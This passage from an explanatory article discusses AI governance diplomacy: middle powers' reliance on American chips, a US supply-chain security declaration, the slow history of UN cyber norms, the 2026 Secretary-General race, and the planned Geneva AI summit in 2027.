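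The middle powers also depend on the countries they would be trying to influence. In November nine of them signed an American declaration on protecting the AI supply chain from theft and illegal transfer, according to the Hong Kong site etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The nine included India, Japan and South Korea, whose markets LaForge and Orr are counting on, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined the call for human control in September. A government can consistently support both the call and the declaration, but one that needs American chips will hesitate before it shuts out American software. China's foreign ministry objected to the declaration and said countries should not form exclusive "small circles" around a technology that belongs to all humanity.

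Talks on cyber security show how slow the UN route can be. According to the Indian Express column, a UN group of experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking other states' critical infrastructure. The next round of talks broke down over self-defence and the laws of war, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and a permanent body has since taken over, but the norms remain non-binding. The column argues that they still matter because they give governments a common language and a habit of consulting each other. They may, but in December 2015, the same year the experts agreed on the norm against attacking infrastructure, hackers widely linked to Russia cut off electricity to part of Ukraine.

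The choice of the next Secretary-General will affect how hard the UN pushes on AI. Guterres, whose term ends at the end of 2026, appointed the advisory body and made AI one of his main causes. Four candidates, including Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, began public hearings in April. The race was still open in November, when Hickok and colleagues called the choice critical for AI. A Secretary-General can bring governments together and bring a danger to the Security Council's attention, but cannot give orders to states. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, so someone who openly wanted to place American and Chinese laboratories under an international agency would be unlikely to get the job.

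LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to bring a shared safety agenda and clear "red lines" that no developer may cross to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Like the earlier summits, the Geneva summit cannot impose anything on a government that disagrees. The United States refused to sign the nonbinding statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later it signed the New Delhi statement, which was also voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI.
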